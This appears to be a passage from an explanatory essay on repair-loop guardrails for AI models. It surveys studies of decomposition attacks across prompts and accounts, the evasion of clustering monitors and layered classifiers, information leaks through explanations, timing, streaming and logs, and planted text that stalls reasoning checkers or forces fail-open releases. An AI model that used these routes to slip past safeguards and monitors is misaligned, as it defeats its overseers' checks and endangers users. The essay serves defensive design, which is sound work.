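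The same study compared checkers that judge single prompts with checkers that judge users. Each checker's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on divided questions. Training on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Brown and colleagues then kept up to thirty of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model read them together. This raised the score on divided questions from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Attackers who mixed in many harmless prompts could still cause a lot of false alarms.

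Agents are also vulnerable. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, file stores and messaging systems. A language model divided each task into an average of six subtasks, and the researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between subtasks. Three guard models not used to build the benchmark each judged about 97% of the subtasks harmless.

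Dividing the tasks cut refusal rates from 88.3–96.4% to 5.5–16.6% for six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the undivided tasks, but 42.7–68.3% of the divided ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had refused only 23.8% of the undivided tasks, and its completion rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%. Divided tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake in carrying them out. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of those failures, so more capable agents may well complete more of these tasks unless their safeguards also improve.

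Kothamasu and colleagues tested agents without a repair loop. A loop that checked each subtask separately would probably have changed little, since guards classified nearly all the subtasks as harmless and a loop repairs only what its checker flags.

### When the attacker uses many accounts

A running record works only if the system can identify which answers reach the same person. If Nora asks half of her questions from a new account, the assistant may start a new list of six empty boxes. She could also have a friend ask the other half.

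*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for detecting cyberattacks spread over several accounts. The monitor groups similar requests from all users. When a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in about 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75.0% at a false alarm rate of 2.7%.

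With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, both monitors did worse, but the grouped monitor still did better than the standard one. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, the grouped monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the standard one caught 55%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so some attackers had already made progress before they were caught. Brown and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring helps against such attacks but does not solve the problem.

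*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that the attacker can open accounts that the service can't connect and can combine the answers elsewhere. The service may then be unable to tell three strangers who each want one piece of a program for their own purposes from one attacker who wants all three. Nothing in the requests distinguishes the two cases, so reading them more carefully can't help.

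Sun and colleagues built 91 synthetic programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. Together, the tasks need 365 pieces of functionality, and the team also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Ten defences were each allowed to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, and none stopped the attacks.

One of the ten was an artificial defence that always knew which piece each request would provide. Its results show why that knowledge isn't enough:

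| How the defence keeps its record | Attacks that succeed | Matching harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| One record per account | 100% | 0% |
| One record per person who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last row is an ideal comparison, because a real service can't see who combines the answers. If the service keeps a single record for all users, it stops the attack but blames harmless users for it. If it keeps a separate record for each account, it misses the attack.

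A defence can do better if harmless users are easy to recognise. When their requests kept coming from the same stable groups of accounts and the attacker's came from new ones, blocking newcomers stopped every first attempt at an attack and also blocked about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. That share rose to 17.5% when harmless users also arrived through new accounts. Retries removed most of the benefit. In calculations that limited refusals of matching harmless requests to 1%, 37% of attacks succeeded within two attempts and 92% within sixteen, even with stable groups.

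Attacks often succeeded on types of task that the defences had not seen before. When the traffic contained many matching harmless requests, every defence that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. When there was only one matching harmless request for each of the attacker's, the best of these defences let 39.8% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 84.2% within five.

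Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how much harmless traffic resembled the attackers' requests. In the monitoring study, the harmless traffic came from ordinary coding and web tasks, so the attackers' requests resembled one another more than they resembled other users' requests. Sun and colleagues deliberately included harmless users who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. When they adapted the grouping monitor to their test, it blocked nothing at the settings that met the limits. A service whose legitimate users rarely need the dangerous pieces is closer to the monitoring study, and one that serves many professional programmers may be closer to Sun and colleagues' test.

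A single record for everybody could work well for a secret as narrow as Nora's, because few outsiders have reason to ask about the boathouse, Sam and Saturday evening. For general programming knowledge, the service needs evidence from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, and controls on where users can run the code they receive. All of these make access harder for some legitimate users, and identity checks also reduce privacy.

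In their model, an attacker gets nothing from a blocked request and has to try again for the missing piece. A repair loop would sometimes return part of that piece instead. A defence could then correctly identify the last dangerous request and still fail, if it sent the request for repair and the partial answer was enough.

### Is the information available elsewhere?

If each piece is harmless and anyone can find it in a library or through a search engine, one assistant may achieve little by withholding it. This objection is especially strong for partial repairs, because a repair loop that removes the most specialised details leaves mainly common knowledge.

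The objection is right for much of the material in older safety tests. Brown and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark that web searches and open models without effective safeguards were enough to solve most existing test tasks. Most of the models they tried scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, a widely used test set. Success on such a test does not show that the attacker gained anything from the stronger model.

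The newer benchmarks try to exclude such cases, and attackers still gain. Qwen2.5-7B alone did about as well as guessing on the fifty biology questions, but it reached 50.6% with help from GPT-5. In DecompBench, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed attempted all 253 undivided tasks and completed none. Sun and colleagues likewise left out every task that their attacker's own model could complete alone.

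These results show that answers to harmless-looking requests can give an attacker something they lack, but they don't show how common this is. Only about 1% of the candidate questions passed the filters in the 2025 benchmark, and the difficulty filter relied on two open models, so someone searching the web patiently might still find answers to some of the fifty questions. The comparison model in DecompBench is also small and old. One of the six agents that completed many divided tasks was GLM-5.3, whose weights are public. An attacker who could remove its refusals might not need to divide the task, so the objection gets stronger as open models improve.

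The argument is much weaker when the information is private. Nora can't look up her own party, and an outsider can't find a company's customer records in a library. Many of the DecompBench tasks involve actions inside an organisation's own systems, such as altering its audit logs, and for those the attacker needs the agent's access as well as its knowledge. A developer can test a repaired answer the same way, by asking how much it would add to what the likely attacker already knows. On Glukhov and colleagues' measure, a partial answer containing only what the attacker already believes has zero leakage, even if it reads like half of a forbidden answer.

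## What the loop reveals about its safeguards

Nora can also study the assistant itself. If she learns which questions lead to a repair and which wordings get through, she can choose better questions. A repair loop can reveal much more than a plain refusal, which shows only that the system declined. It often does so through features that help honest users and developers.

| What gets out | Who sees it | What they can learn |
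|---|---|---|
| The rule that the draft broke | The user and, with an agent, anyone who can read its messages | Which subjects the checker looks for |
| The passage that changed | A user who sees both versions | Which words or facts the checker flagged |
| A suggested rewording | The user | A wording that the system accepts |
| A longer wait | Anyone who can time the replies | Whether the loop made repairs, and roughly how many |
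| Unsafe text shown before its withdrawal | The user | Part of the forbidden answer |
| Drafts kept in logs | Staff, contractors and intruders | Whole drafts, with the checker's verdict on each |

A silent repair can reveal less than a refusal. If the loop replaces a draft that leaks information with one based on Nora's own calendar and the market's opening hours, nothing in the text shows that a checker intervened. But a delay, or a glimpse of the first draft, can still reveal the repair.

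### Explanations, scores and suggestions

Some services already tell developers which policy triggered a block. When a safety classifier stops one of Anthropic's models, the developer's software receives a policy category and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. In the documented example, the category is "cyber" and the explanation is that the request could enable cyber harm. An attacker learns little from this because the policy is public. The more precisely an explanation identifies the condition that triggered the block, the more it helps an attacker.

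RAIL Guard can return far more detail. Verma and colleagues describe an option that sends the evaluation back to the client, the software that called the guardrail, so that the original model or another one can rewrite the answer. The evaluation contains a score and a confidence level for each of the eight qualities. In the more thorough mode, it also lists specific problems and suggested improvements. A rewriter needs this information, but if an application passed it on to users, they could see whether a small change of wording had brought a failing answer closer to the threshold, which a yes-or-no verdict would not show.

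The clickable questions that Torkian and Zhou added to Carolina Guide have a milder side effect, which is that a student can compare a rejected question with the suggested rewordings and see roughly where the boundary lies. The suggestions lead only to permitted material, so they don't help the student get around the rules. Neither paper describes an attack on these features.

Showing an edit can reveal the secret as well as the rule. If the assistant tells Nora it removed a location from its answer, she knows there is a location to find. Refusals can reveal even more. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examined what models wrote when given a protected value and an adversarial task. The value appeared in 52 of 895 final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it. A fixed refusal avoids this because no model writes it with the secret in view.

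### What the delay gives away

Each repair takes time, so a slow answer can reveal that the loop made repairs. Suppose the assistant normally answers in three seconds and each repair adds four. Nora asks about Friday, Saturday and Sunday in turn. All three answers are harmless, but the answer about Saturday takes eleven seconds. She can guess that the loop made two repairs, and that somebody is hiding something about Saturday.

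Real delays also depend on answer length and server load. A developer could add random delays to hide the difference, but *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a study of timing leaks between customers who share an AI server, notes that such delays average out over repeated requests. If the random delay has a standard deviation of ten seconds, the average over 25 requests has a standard deviation of two seconds. Nora's eight-second gap then becomes detectable again, if the delays are independent and the loop handles each request the same way.

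Releasing every answer after the same delay would hide the number of rounds, as long as the loop always finished by then, but every user would wait as long as the slowest permitted repair. Releasing answers at a few fixed times, say after four, eight or sixteen seconds, would reduce the wait but reveal a little more about the number of rounds.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a safety check can slow down a response and that a notice about a check does not mean they broke a rule. If many harmless requests also trigger checks, a delay reveals less about any particular request.

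### Drafts that reach a screen or a log

Chatbots often stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing, so Nora may read words before a repair loop can rewrite them. If "Sam is hosting your surprise party" appears and then vanishes, she still knows about the party and who is hosting it. She can also compare the deleted text with its replacement to see what the checker flagged.

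*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a classifier that runs only on the finished answer may flag harmful text after the user has seen it. Holding back the whole answer until it is checked prevents this but removes the speed advantage of streaming. Checking the text as it arrives is a compromise, but the guard can stop an answer that would have stayed safe or stop a harmful one too late.

Providers balance speed and safety differently. By default, Amazon Bedrock holds back each chunk of text until its guardrail has scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Microsoft has offered approved customers an option that releases text immediately, but warned that users may see some harmful passages before the filter responds.

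Even checking each chunk before release does not hide everything. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a guard whose rules each combine two text patterns. The guard stops the answer just before the chunk that would complete a pair. In about 202,000 test cases, its decisions matched those of a simpler method that rescans all the text each time. But a rule that combined "Saturday" with "boathouse" would let Nora read whichever word came first, and where the text stopped would hint at the reason. The guard also recognises only the patterns on its list.

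A repair loop can avoid these problems by showing nothing until a draft has passed the final check. OpenAI does something similar for users who may be violating its policies. According to its *safety checks* documentation, the service delays streaming while it runs additional checks, and shows none of the text if the answer fails.

Logs can hold the same drafts for much longer. Carolina Guide logs every intermediate decision and output so that its operators can audit it, and RAIL Guard keeps a history of each repair. These records help developers find the checker's mistakes, but they also pair each unsafe draft with the verdict and the version that passed, which is what an intruder would need to study the checker. Nora may not need to break in to see them, because she may be the one who administers the family account.

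Frost's guard has a test mode that logs the rule involved and the position in the text but none of the generated content. This protects the drafts, but a developer couldn't measure how much of a secret survived a repair. One compromise is to store a sample of full drafts separately, let few people read them, and delete them early.

### Why layers protect less when users can tell them apart

Developers often combine several safeguards and hope that each will catch what the others miss. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of this idea. The system it tested had three layers: a classifier that read the request, a main model that could refuse, and a second classifier that read the answer. The system blocked harmful content without trying to repair it.

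PAP, an earlier attack that rephrases requests persuasively, succeeded 0% of the time against this system on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. STACK, which attacks the layers separately, succeeded 71% of the time. Both attacks had 40 rephrasings per request, and only answers with the highest harm rating counted as successes. The attacker could not see inside the layers but could tell which one had blocked a request.

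That last detail matters a great deal. Suppose each of two classifiers misses one attempt in 100, independently of the other. An attacker who sees only the final result needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who can tell them apart can get past the first in about 100 attempts, keep what worked, and get past the second in about 100 more. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, the average number of attempts falls from

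1 / (m₁ × m₂)

to

1/m₁ + 1/m₂

The combined miss rate is still one in 10,000 for random attempts, but it no longer measures how hard the attacker's task is. The shortcut works fully only if the solutions for different layers don't interfere with each other. In the STACK experiment they interfered somewhat, and STACK did worse than PAP when the classifiers were switched off.

The classifiers were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defenders. But the 71% came from the best of four versions of the attack, and the main model was fairly small. McKenzie and colleagues also report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. Both models have since been superseded.

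Hiding which layer objected would not have stopped every attack. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on a different system that they fully controlled, then used it on the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time. This figure may be slightly high because, to save time, they selected the most promising versions by testing them on the target's individual classifiers.

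Their advice to defenders follows from the two results. Refusals should look similar whichever layer produced them, for instance by having the main model write them all. Every request should pass through all the stages, even after an early stage flags it, so that response time doesn't reveal which stage flagged it. Developers should also restrict access to their safeguard models and closely related models, and train the safeguard models on private data, to make attacks prepared elsewhere less effective.

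The same advice applies to a repair loop with a separate final checker. If the refusal shown when the loop runs out of retries differs from the one shown when a draft fails the final check, a user can tell that a draft got past the first checker. Using the same message for both removes that clue. Anthropic's current format distinguishes two of the layers, since a classifier's refusal carries a special code and the model's own refusal is ordinary text. Developers need that code to handle refusals correctly, but McKenzie and colleagues recommend removing this kind of difference.

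An attacker may not need explicit clues, since Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that observed outputs can be enough to approximate a guardrail's rules.

### Detecting repeated attempts

Even if every refusal is identical, an attacker can still tell that an attempt failed, and with enough attempts can learn from that alone. A service might therefore look for repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests to catch attacks spread over several accounts, so it should also detect someone trying many versions of one request.

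Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested this with 35 harmful requests and two automated attacks, BPJ and PAIR. The attacker saw only whether the system allowed or blocked each attempt. The table shows the share of requests that eventually got through.

| Attack | Classifier without memory | With clustering | With clustering, after the attack adapts |
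|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

Clustering stopped nearly all the standard attacks because their attempts resembled one another. The adapted attacks either made the attempts look unrelated, so that no large group formed, or misled the model that judged each group. The first method still worked at least 89% of the time when the attacker and defender used different models to measure similarity. It also got 94% of the requests past a second monitor, which compared summaries of the requests as well as their wording.

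Clustering also blocked 3.5% of harmless users' requests, ten times as many as the classifier alone. An attacker could make this worse by getting the monitor to block an ordinary topic. Doing so with 250 requests, or 0.1% of the traffic, raised the share of harmless requests blocked by about five percentage points.

These results don't rule out every defence with a memory. Both monitors grouped requests by similarity and used general-purpose models instead of classifiers trained for the task. Sabolić and colleagues also counted an attack as successful once the request got through, without checking whether a model would answer it. A repair loop could compare its flagged drafts as well as the requests, since differently worded questions about Saturday may produce much the same leaking draft. An attacker has less direct control over the drafts, so this comparison might be harder to evade, but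 the study did not test it.

Query limits slow down repeated attempts. PAIR had up to 9,600 attempts per harmful request and BPJ up to 250,000. At 100 requests a day, one account would need 96 days to make 9,600 attempts. An attacker can go faster by using many accounts, because activity is hard to link across them. A limit also does little against an attack prepared elsewhere, like the one that succeeded 33% of the time with only 40 rephrasings per request.

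Limits should apply to individual users where possible. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each of their users so it can suspend one offender's access. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

### What to tell the user

Honest users have a good claim to know when a guardrail has changed their answer. A patient may assume that repaired medical advice is complete when the rewriter has removed a detail they needed. If the guardrail flagged the answer by mistake, an explanation also gives the user a chance to correct the error. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and alternatives.

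*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such explanations weaken security when an attacker can read them. It tested agent guardrails against an attacker who could alter both the messages and the data that the agent received. In one example, a tenant asks an agent to adjust the rent to match a landlord's notice, and the attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. A fixed refusal stops the theft but also the rent change. If the guardrail explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two payment records, the attacker can forge another record. A better message points out that the tenant asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker learns of no condition that a forgery could satisfy.

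FORK trains a guardrail to write this last kind of message by repeatedly testing it against an attacker that reads the messages. It stores the lessons as written instructions and doesn't change the model.

| Message after a block | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation without training | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation with FORK's training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

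Untrained explanations helped attackers much more than they helped users, even though the guardrail already had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks. On another benchmark, where the attacker did not read the explanations, they raised the attack success rate only from 1.2% to 2.7%.

FORK's training also improved the guardrail's decisions, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. A further test with a stronger guardrail model isolated it by keeping the trained decisions and replacing the fixed refusal with trained explanations. The share of completed tasks rose from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%. This is good evidence that an explanation can help users without helping attackers. However, Man and colleagues trained each version only once, and they studied blocked actions, not rewritten answers.

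Most services could reasonably compromise by telling users that the system changed an answer, naming the published policy involved, and suggesting something the system can do within the original request. They can hide the checker's scores, the rejected drafts, the number of rounds and which layer flagged the problem. A user who disputes the change could ask for review by a person, who can see those details and consider who is asking.

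Nora is a harder case because even a notice that the assistant changed its answer would tell her that her family is hiding something. Instead, when the family sets up the assistant, it could explain that relatives can mark messages as private and that it will leave those messages out of its answers to everyone else. Nora would then know the rule without finding out when it applied to her.

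## Overloading the service through repeated regeneration

An attacker who only wants the assistant to stop working benefits more from a draft that fails than from one that passes, because each failure makes the service write and check another draft. One short message can therefore make the service use computing power on several rounds.

### What one request can cost

A request whose first draft passes takes two model calls, one to write the draft and one to check it. A request that uses up a budget of three repairs takes eight: the original draft, three rewrites and four checks. If each draft or rewrite takes g tokens and each check takes c, then B drafts cost

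B × (g + c)

Suppose a draft takes 500 tokens and a check takes c = 100 tokens. If something in the text makes each check 20 times longer, c rises to 2,000.

| Request | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First draft passes | 2 | 600 |
| Three repairs | 8 | 2,400 |
| First draft passes after a long check | 2 | 2,500 |
| Three repairs, every check long | 8 | 10,000 |

Retries and long checks each multiply the cost by about four, and together by almost 17. These figures count only the text that models write. The models also have to reread the question, the draft and the policies in each round, which usually costs less per token than writing.

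A developer who measures the repair loop on normal traffic will find that it adds almost no computing. With the error rates from the earlier retry example, a request that produces a harmful draft 1% of the time needs 1.06 drafts on average, or about 640 tokens. A request that produces one 90% of the time needs 3.4 drafts, or about 2,020 tokens.

A few large requests can take up much of a service's capacity. If 5% of requests use 10,000 tokens and the rest use 600, the large ones account for 47% of all tokens. Delays grow faster than the load. In the simplest model of a queue, when a service is busy 80% of the time, requests wait about four times as long as they take to handle. If 1% of those requests then go from 600 tokens to 10,000, the service is busy 93% of the time and the wait rises to about 12 times the handling time.

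OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, calls the general problem unbounded consumption. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. This can cause an outage or "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the bill of a company that pays its cloud provider by use. Sauter notes in *Beyond DoS* that the category replaced a 2023 entry called Model Denial of Service. Unbounded consumption was tenth on the 2025 list. According to SC Media, it is sixth in the new edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August.

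Retry loops can run up bills even without an attacker. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending from 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Khan looked for projects with such complaints, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

### Requests that never pass

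The simplest way for an attacker to use up the retry budget is to ask about a subject that the main model will answer but the checker treats strictly, so that the checker keeps rejecting the model's drafts. Nora's question about why Sam needs the boathouse is a good candidate. A plainly forbidden request often fails to use up the budget, because the model refuses it and the checker passes the refusal as safe.

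Such requests seem to be rare in ordinary use. In PolicyMem's tests, at most one flagged answer in 1,000 still failed after three rewrites, the maximum allowed. But an attacker needs to find only one and can then send it as often as the service allows.

### Harmless requests that look unsafe

An attacker can also cause false alarms on other people's requests. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first posted in October 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) added innocuous-looking text to a prompt template, the fixed wording that an app puts around each user's request. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests across mathematics, programming and general questions.

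To do this, the attacker must change the template, for example through a flaw in the user's software or by persuading the user to install a doctored version. The 97% result also required access to the checker's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard. In another version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues trained ChatGPT on 20 poisoned examples, after which it refused 78% of harmless requests. Someone with this much access could often break the app outright, but false refusals look like the result of an overcautious checker, so the attack may go unnoticed for longer.

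Zhang and colleagues studied safeguards that refuse whatever they flag. A repair loop might rescue some of these requests, but it could also make the attack use more of the service's computing resources. PolicyMem's assessor reads the question along with every draft, so text added to the question would remain in its input however the rewriter changed the answer. A harmless question about the weather could then go through four drafts and still be refused. This is an inference, since the study did not include a repair loop.

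By contrast, an attacker needs no access to anyone's software to get an ordinary topic blocked by a shared monitor like those Sabolić and colleagues tested.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, argues that the share of harmless requests a guardrail blocks measures availability. Developers often treat these false alarms as a matter of convenience. In a repair loop, they also increase compute use, because each one triggers at least one more rewrite and check.

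### Text that prolongs the check

Some checkers write out an analysis before giving a verdict. This helps them judge difficult cases, but the length of the analysis depends partly on the text being checked, which an attacker may have written. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues exploited this weakness in guardrails for agents. Their attacker had no access to the agent or the guardrail and could only plant text in a web page, file or other material the agent would read.

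The team developed the text on one open model and then tested it on eight, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The text made the guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. On one of these models, six earlier methods of slowing down language models increased the output by at most 20%.

In working systems, the effect varied widely. The largest delay, 148 times the normal one, occurred in a system whose agents sent messages to one another, where a single check took more than 12 minutes. On average, checks took about eight to ten times as long when the text was in a message between agents or in a tool's output, and 1.6 times as long when it was in the user's own instruction. When several agents shared one checker, a single poisoned document reduced the amount of work the system completed in a given time by 23.3%, and agents doing harmless work waited 113 to 146 seconds.

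Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning guardrails, not repair loops, so the claim that retries would multiply this overhead is an inference. The 10,000-token example assumes the planted text stays in the checker's input in every round. If the checker reads only the draft, and the first rewrite drops the planted text, only the first check is long and the total is 4,300 tokens.

The closest evidence comes from a guardrail for desktop agents that checks each action in three ways. All three checks read the same planted text, and together they generated 9,284 tokens instead of the usual 504. One check generated only about a quarter as much as each of the others, so repeated checks don't always multiply the output in full. The researchers also had to force the guardrail to keep generating past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do.

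For Nora's family, the likely attacker is the prankster cousin, who can write in the shared calendar. If an entry there made the checks take longer, Nora would wait minutes for an answer whenever she asked about her week, even though her question was harmless.

### When the checker doesn't finish in time

A time limit stops a long check but leaves the draft without a verdict. A fail-open system then lets the draft through, while a fail-closed system blocks it.

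Zhou and colleagues compared the two using an agent that attempted ten shopping tasks on a test website while a guardrail checked each action. When the guardrail had no time limit, planted text on the site raised the average delay per step from 1.3 to 35.3 seconds, and the agent completed four tasks instead of five. The team then limited each check to 30 seconds.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Delay per step | Timeouts |
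|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, fail-open | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

Fail-open appears to work best when judged by the number of completed tasks, which doesn't measure safety. In the checkout task, the guardrail timed out 10 times over the agent's 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and submitted a transaction without any review. The one extra completed task could easily be chance, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that the timeouts also let the agent take some harmless actions that the guardrail would have wrongly blocked.

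The fail-closed setup blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, which is the result an attacker trying to cause an outage would want. It was also the slowest setup. Its average delay per step exceeded the 30-second limit, which suggests that some steps needed more than one check.

If the service fails open, it releases content unchecked when the checker times out or goes down. An attacker who can slow the checker enough can therefore get unsafe content through without finding wording that the checker misses. Zhou and colleagues report that a guardrail under sustained attack in their multi-agent system passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

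A repair loop that fails open is especially risky after the first round, because every remaining draft answers a request the checker has already flagged. In the earlier mix, where one request in 100 comes from an attacker, about 1.9% of first drafts are harmful, compared with about 13% of second drafts. A draft released by a timeout during the second check would therefore be about seven times as likely to be harmful as one released by a timeout during the first.

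Failing open is nevertheless common. Microsoft stated in its late 2025 documentation that if its content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response then contains an error message, so a developer can write software that withholds the answer when the message appears. A developer who doesn't know about the message will deliver unfiltered text.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found fail-open handling in 30. For example, an optional safeguard in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code records the action as allowed. Two later safeguards would block the action if they detected an error, but by then the error looks like an ordinary approval.

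Fail-open code does not always give an attacker a way in. Weng and colleagues judged 23 of 146 such flaws technically exploitable. Correcting the flaw would have narrowed the attack in only one of those 23 cases, and would not have stopped it completely in any of them.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system for keeping confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, takes the opposite approach. The system blocks a prompt if the checker fails, returns an unclear verdict, or takes longer than ten seconds, because nobody can undo a leak, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. That makes sense for occasional faults, but an attacker who can cause timeouts at will could stop the developer from working altogether.

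A system can fail closed and still offer a few safe actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a safeguard for robots that rejects ordinary actions when its checks fail but allows a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Similarly, while the checker is down, Nora's assistant could show her the calendar entries she wrote herself. It would have no new text to check, and she would keep part of the service.

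### One budget for all the rounds

A single token budget for each request, covering every draft, rewrite and check, is a better limit than a cap on the number of repairs, because three repairs can take 2,400 tokens or 10,000. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, a request in the example can still have three ordinary repairs. If the first check takes 2,000 tokens, the request has used 2,500 after one round. The remaining 500 would cover a rewrite but not the check that must follow it, so the loop should refuse the request. Reserving enough tokens for the next check before starting a rewrite prevents the budget from running out on an unchecked draft.

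*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a similar budget for agents, with separate counters for retries, delay and money. Failed attempts count too, because they use time and money. A repair loop needs the time counter as well as the token counter, because a request can use up time while waiting for an overloaded checker.

Budgets work best when the system checks them before it spends. Khan notes that many existing tools add up the cost after each call, so they detect overruns too late. Khan's program reserves the estimated cost of a call before making it and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. The program never exceeded its budget in 382 sessions with live models, but its standard estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. A repair loop with such cautious estimates would refuse many requests that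 it had the budget to repair.

Two calls that run at the same time can also spend the same money twice. When several of Khan's agents drew on one budget without coordination, they overspent in all 30 trials. A counter that handled one withdrawal at a time prevented this in all 30. CareGuardAI runs two checkers in parallel, so a budget for such a loop would need a similar counter.

Some models generate hidden reasoning that the customer pays for, and Khan notes that a limit on output length doesn't cover it. A developer who uses such a model as a checker has to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning. Otherwise, planted text could make the checker reason for longer despite the output limit.

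A budget limits the damage from a single request but does not restore service to the person who made it. If the cousin's calendar entry uses up the budget each time, Nora still gets a refusal, but the rest of the family can keep using the assistant.

### Checkers that write less

An attacker can do little to prolong the output of a checker that returns only a verdict, such as PolicyMem's assessor, which calculates its verdict instead of writing an analysis. The guardrail for desktop agents in *From Shield to Target* writes a brief analysis, normally about 170 tokens per check. In training it had learned to stop early, so it resisted the planted text until the team forced it to continue.

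A checker that gives only a short verdict loses the benefit of a written analysis, which can help it notice harm that depends on context, such as a hint about where Nora learned to row. One compromise is to let checks that need little computation decide the easy cases. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that protects web applications from users who try to reach data they have no right to see. The guardrail made 88% to 90% of its decisions with fixed rules, without calling a language model. The rules stopped all the attacks they could recognise from the request alone, but they missed a case in which the application's response leaked data, which a language model caught by inspecting the responses.

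An attacker can respond by sending only requests that need the expensive check. *GateDrain* (2026) studies a related attack on a service in which a small local model handles the easy requests and passes the rest to the cloud. In simulations, the attack raised the share of harmless cloud requests that missed a 100-millisecond deadline from 7.8% to 94.9%. The proposed defence limits how many requests go to the cloud and has the small model answer the rest. A repair loop can't simply copy this defence, because the small checker may wrongly approve the cases that needed the larger one. When the larger checker is at capacity, the loop should refuse those cases or keep them waiting.

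Filtering out the planted text beforehand doesn't look promising. A widely used detector of planted instructions put the probability that Zhou and colleagues' texts were an attack below 0.1%. The team also warns that more capable guardrails can produce longer analyses because they follow instructions more faithfully, but its own evidence is mixed. In the web-agent test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4.5 times as much as usual, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 39 times as much. The check therefore needs a length limit even with a better model.

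### Queues, charges and early refusal

Harmless agents in the multi-agent test waited because one long check held up all the others. A service can reduce such delays by giving repairs a separate queue and a fixed share of its computing power, so that clean first drafts don't wait behind them. A first check can also be long, so the service should stop any check that exceeds a short limit and move it to the slower repair queue. OWASP similarly recommends limiting the number of queued actions and designing systems to keep partly working under heavy load.

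Separate queues waste some capacity when there are few repairs. They can also widen the difference in delay that reveals a repair.

Limits on each user should count computation rather than requests, because some requests use far more computation than others. At 100 requests a day, a normal user in the example uses 60,000 tokens, while an attacker who triggers three repairs with long checks on every request uses a million. The count should include drafts the user never sees. If a service charges only for delivered text, an attacker can make it generate and discard thousands of drafts while paying for only a few short refusals.

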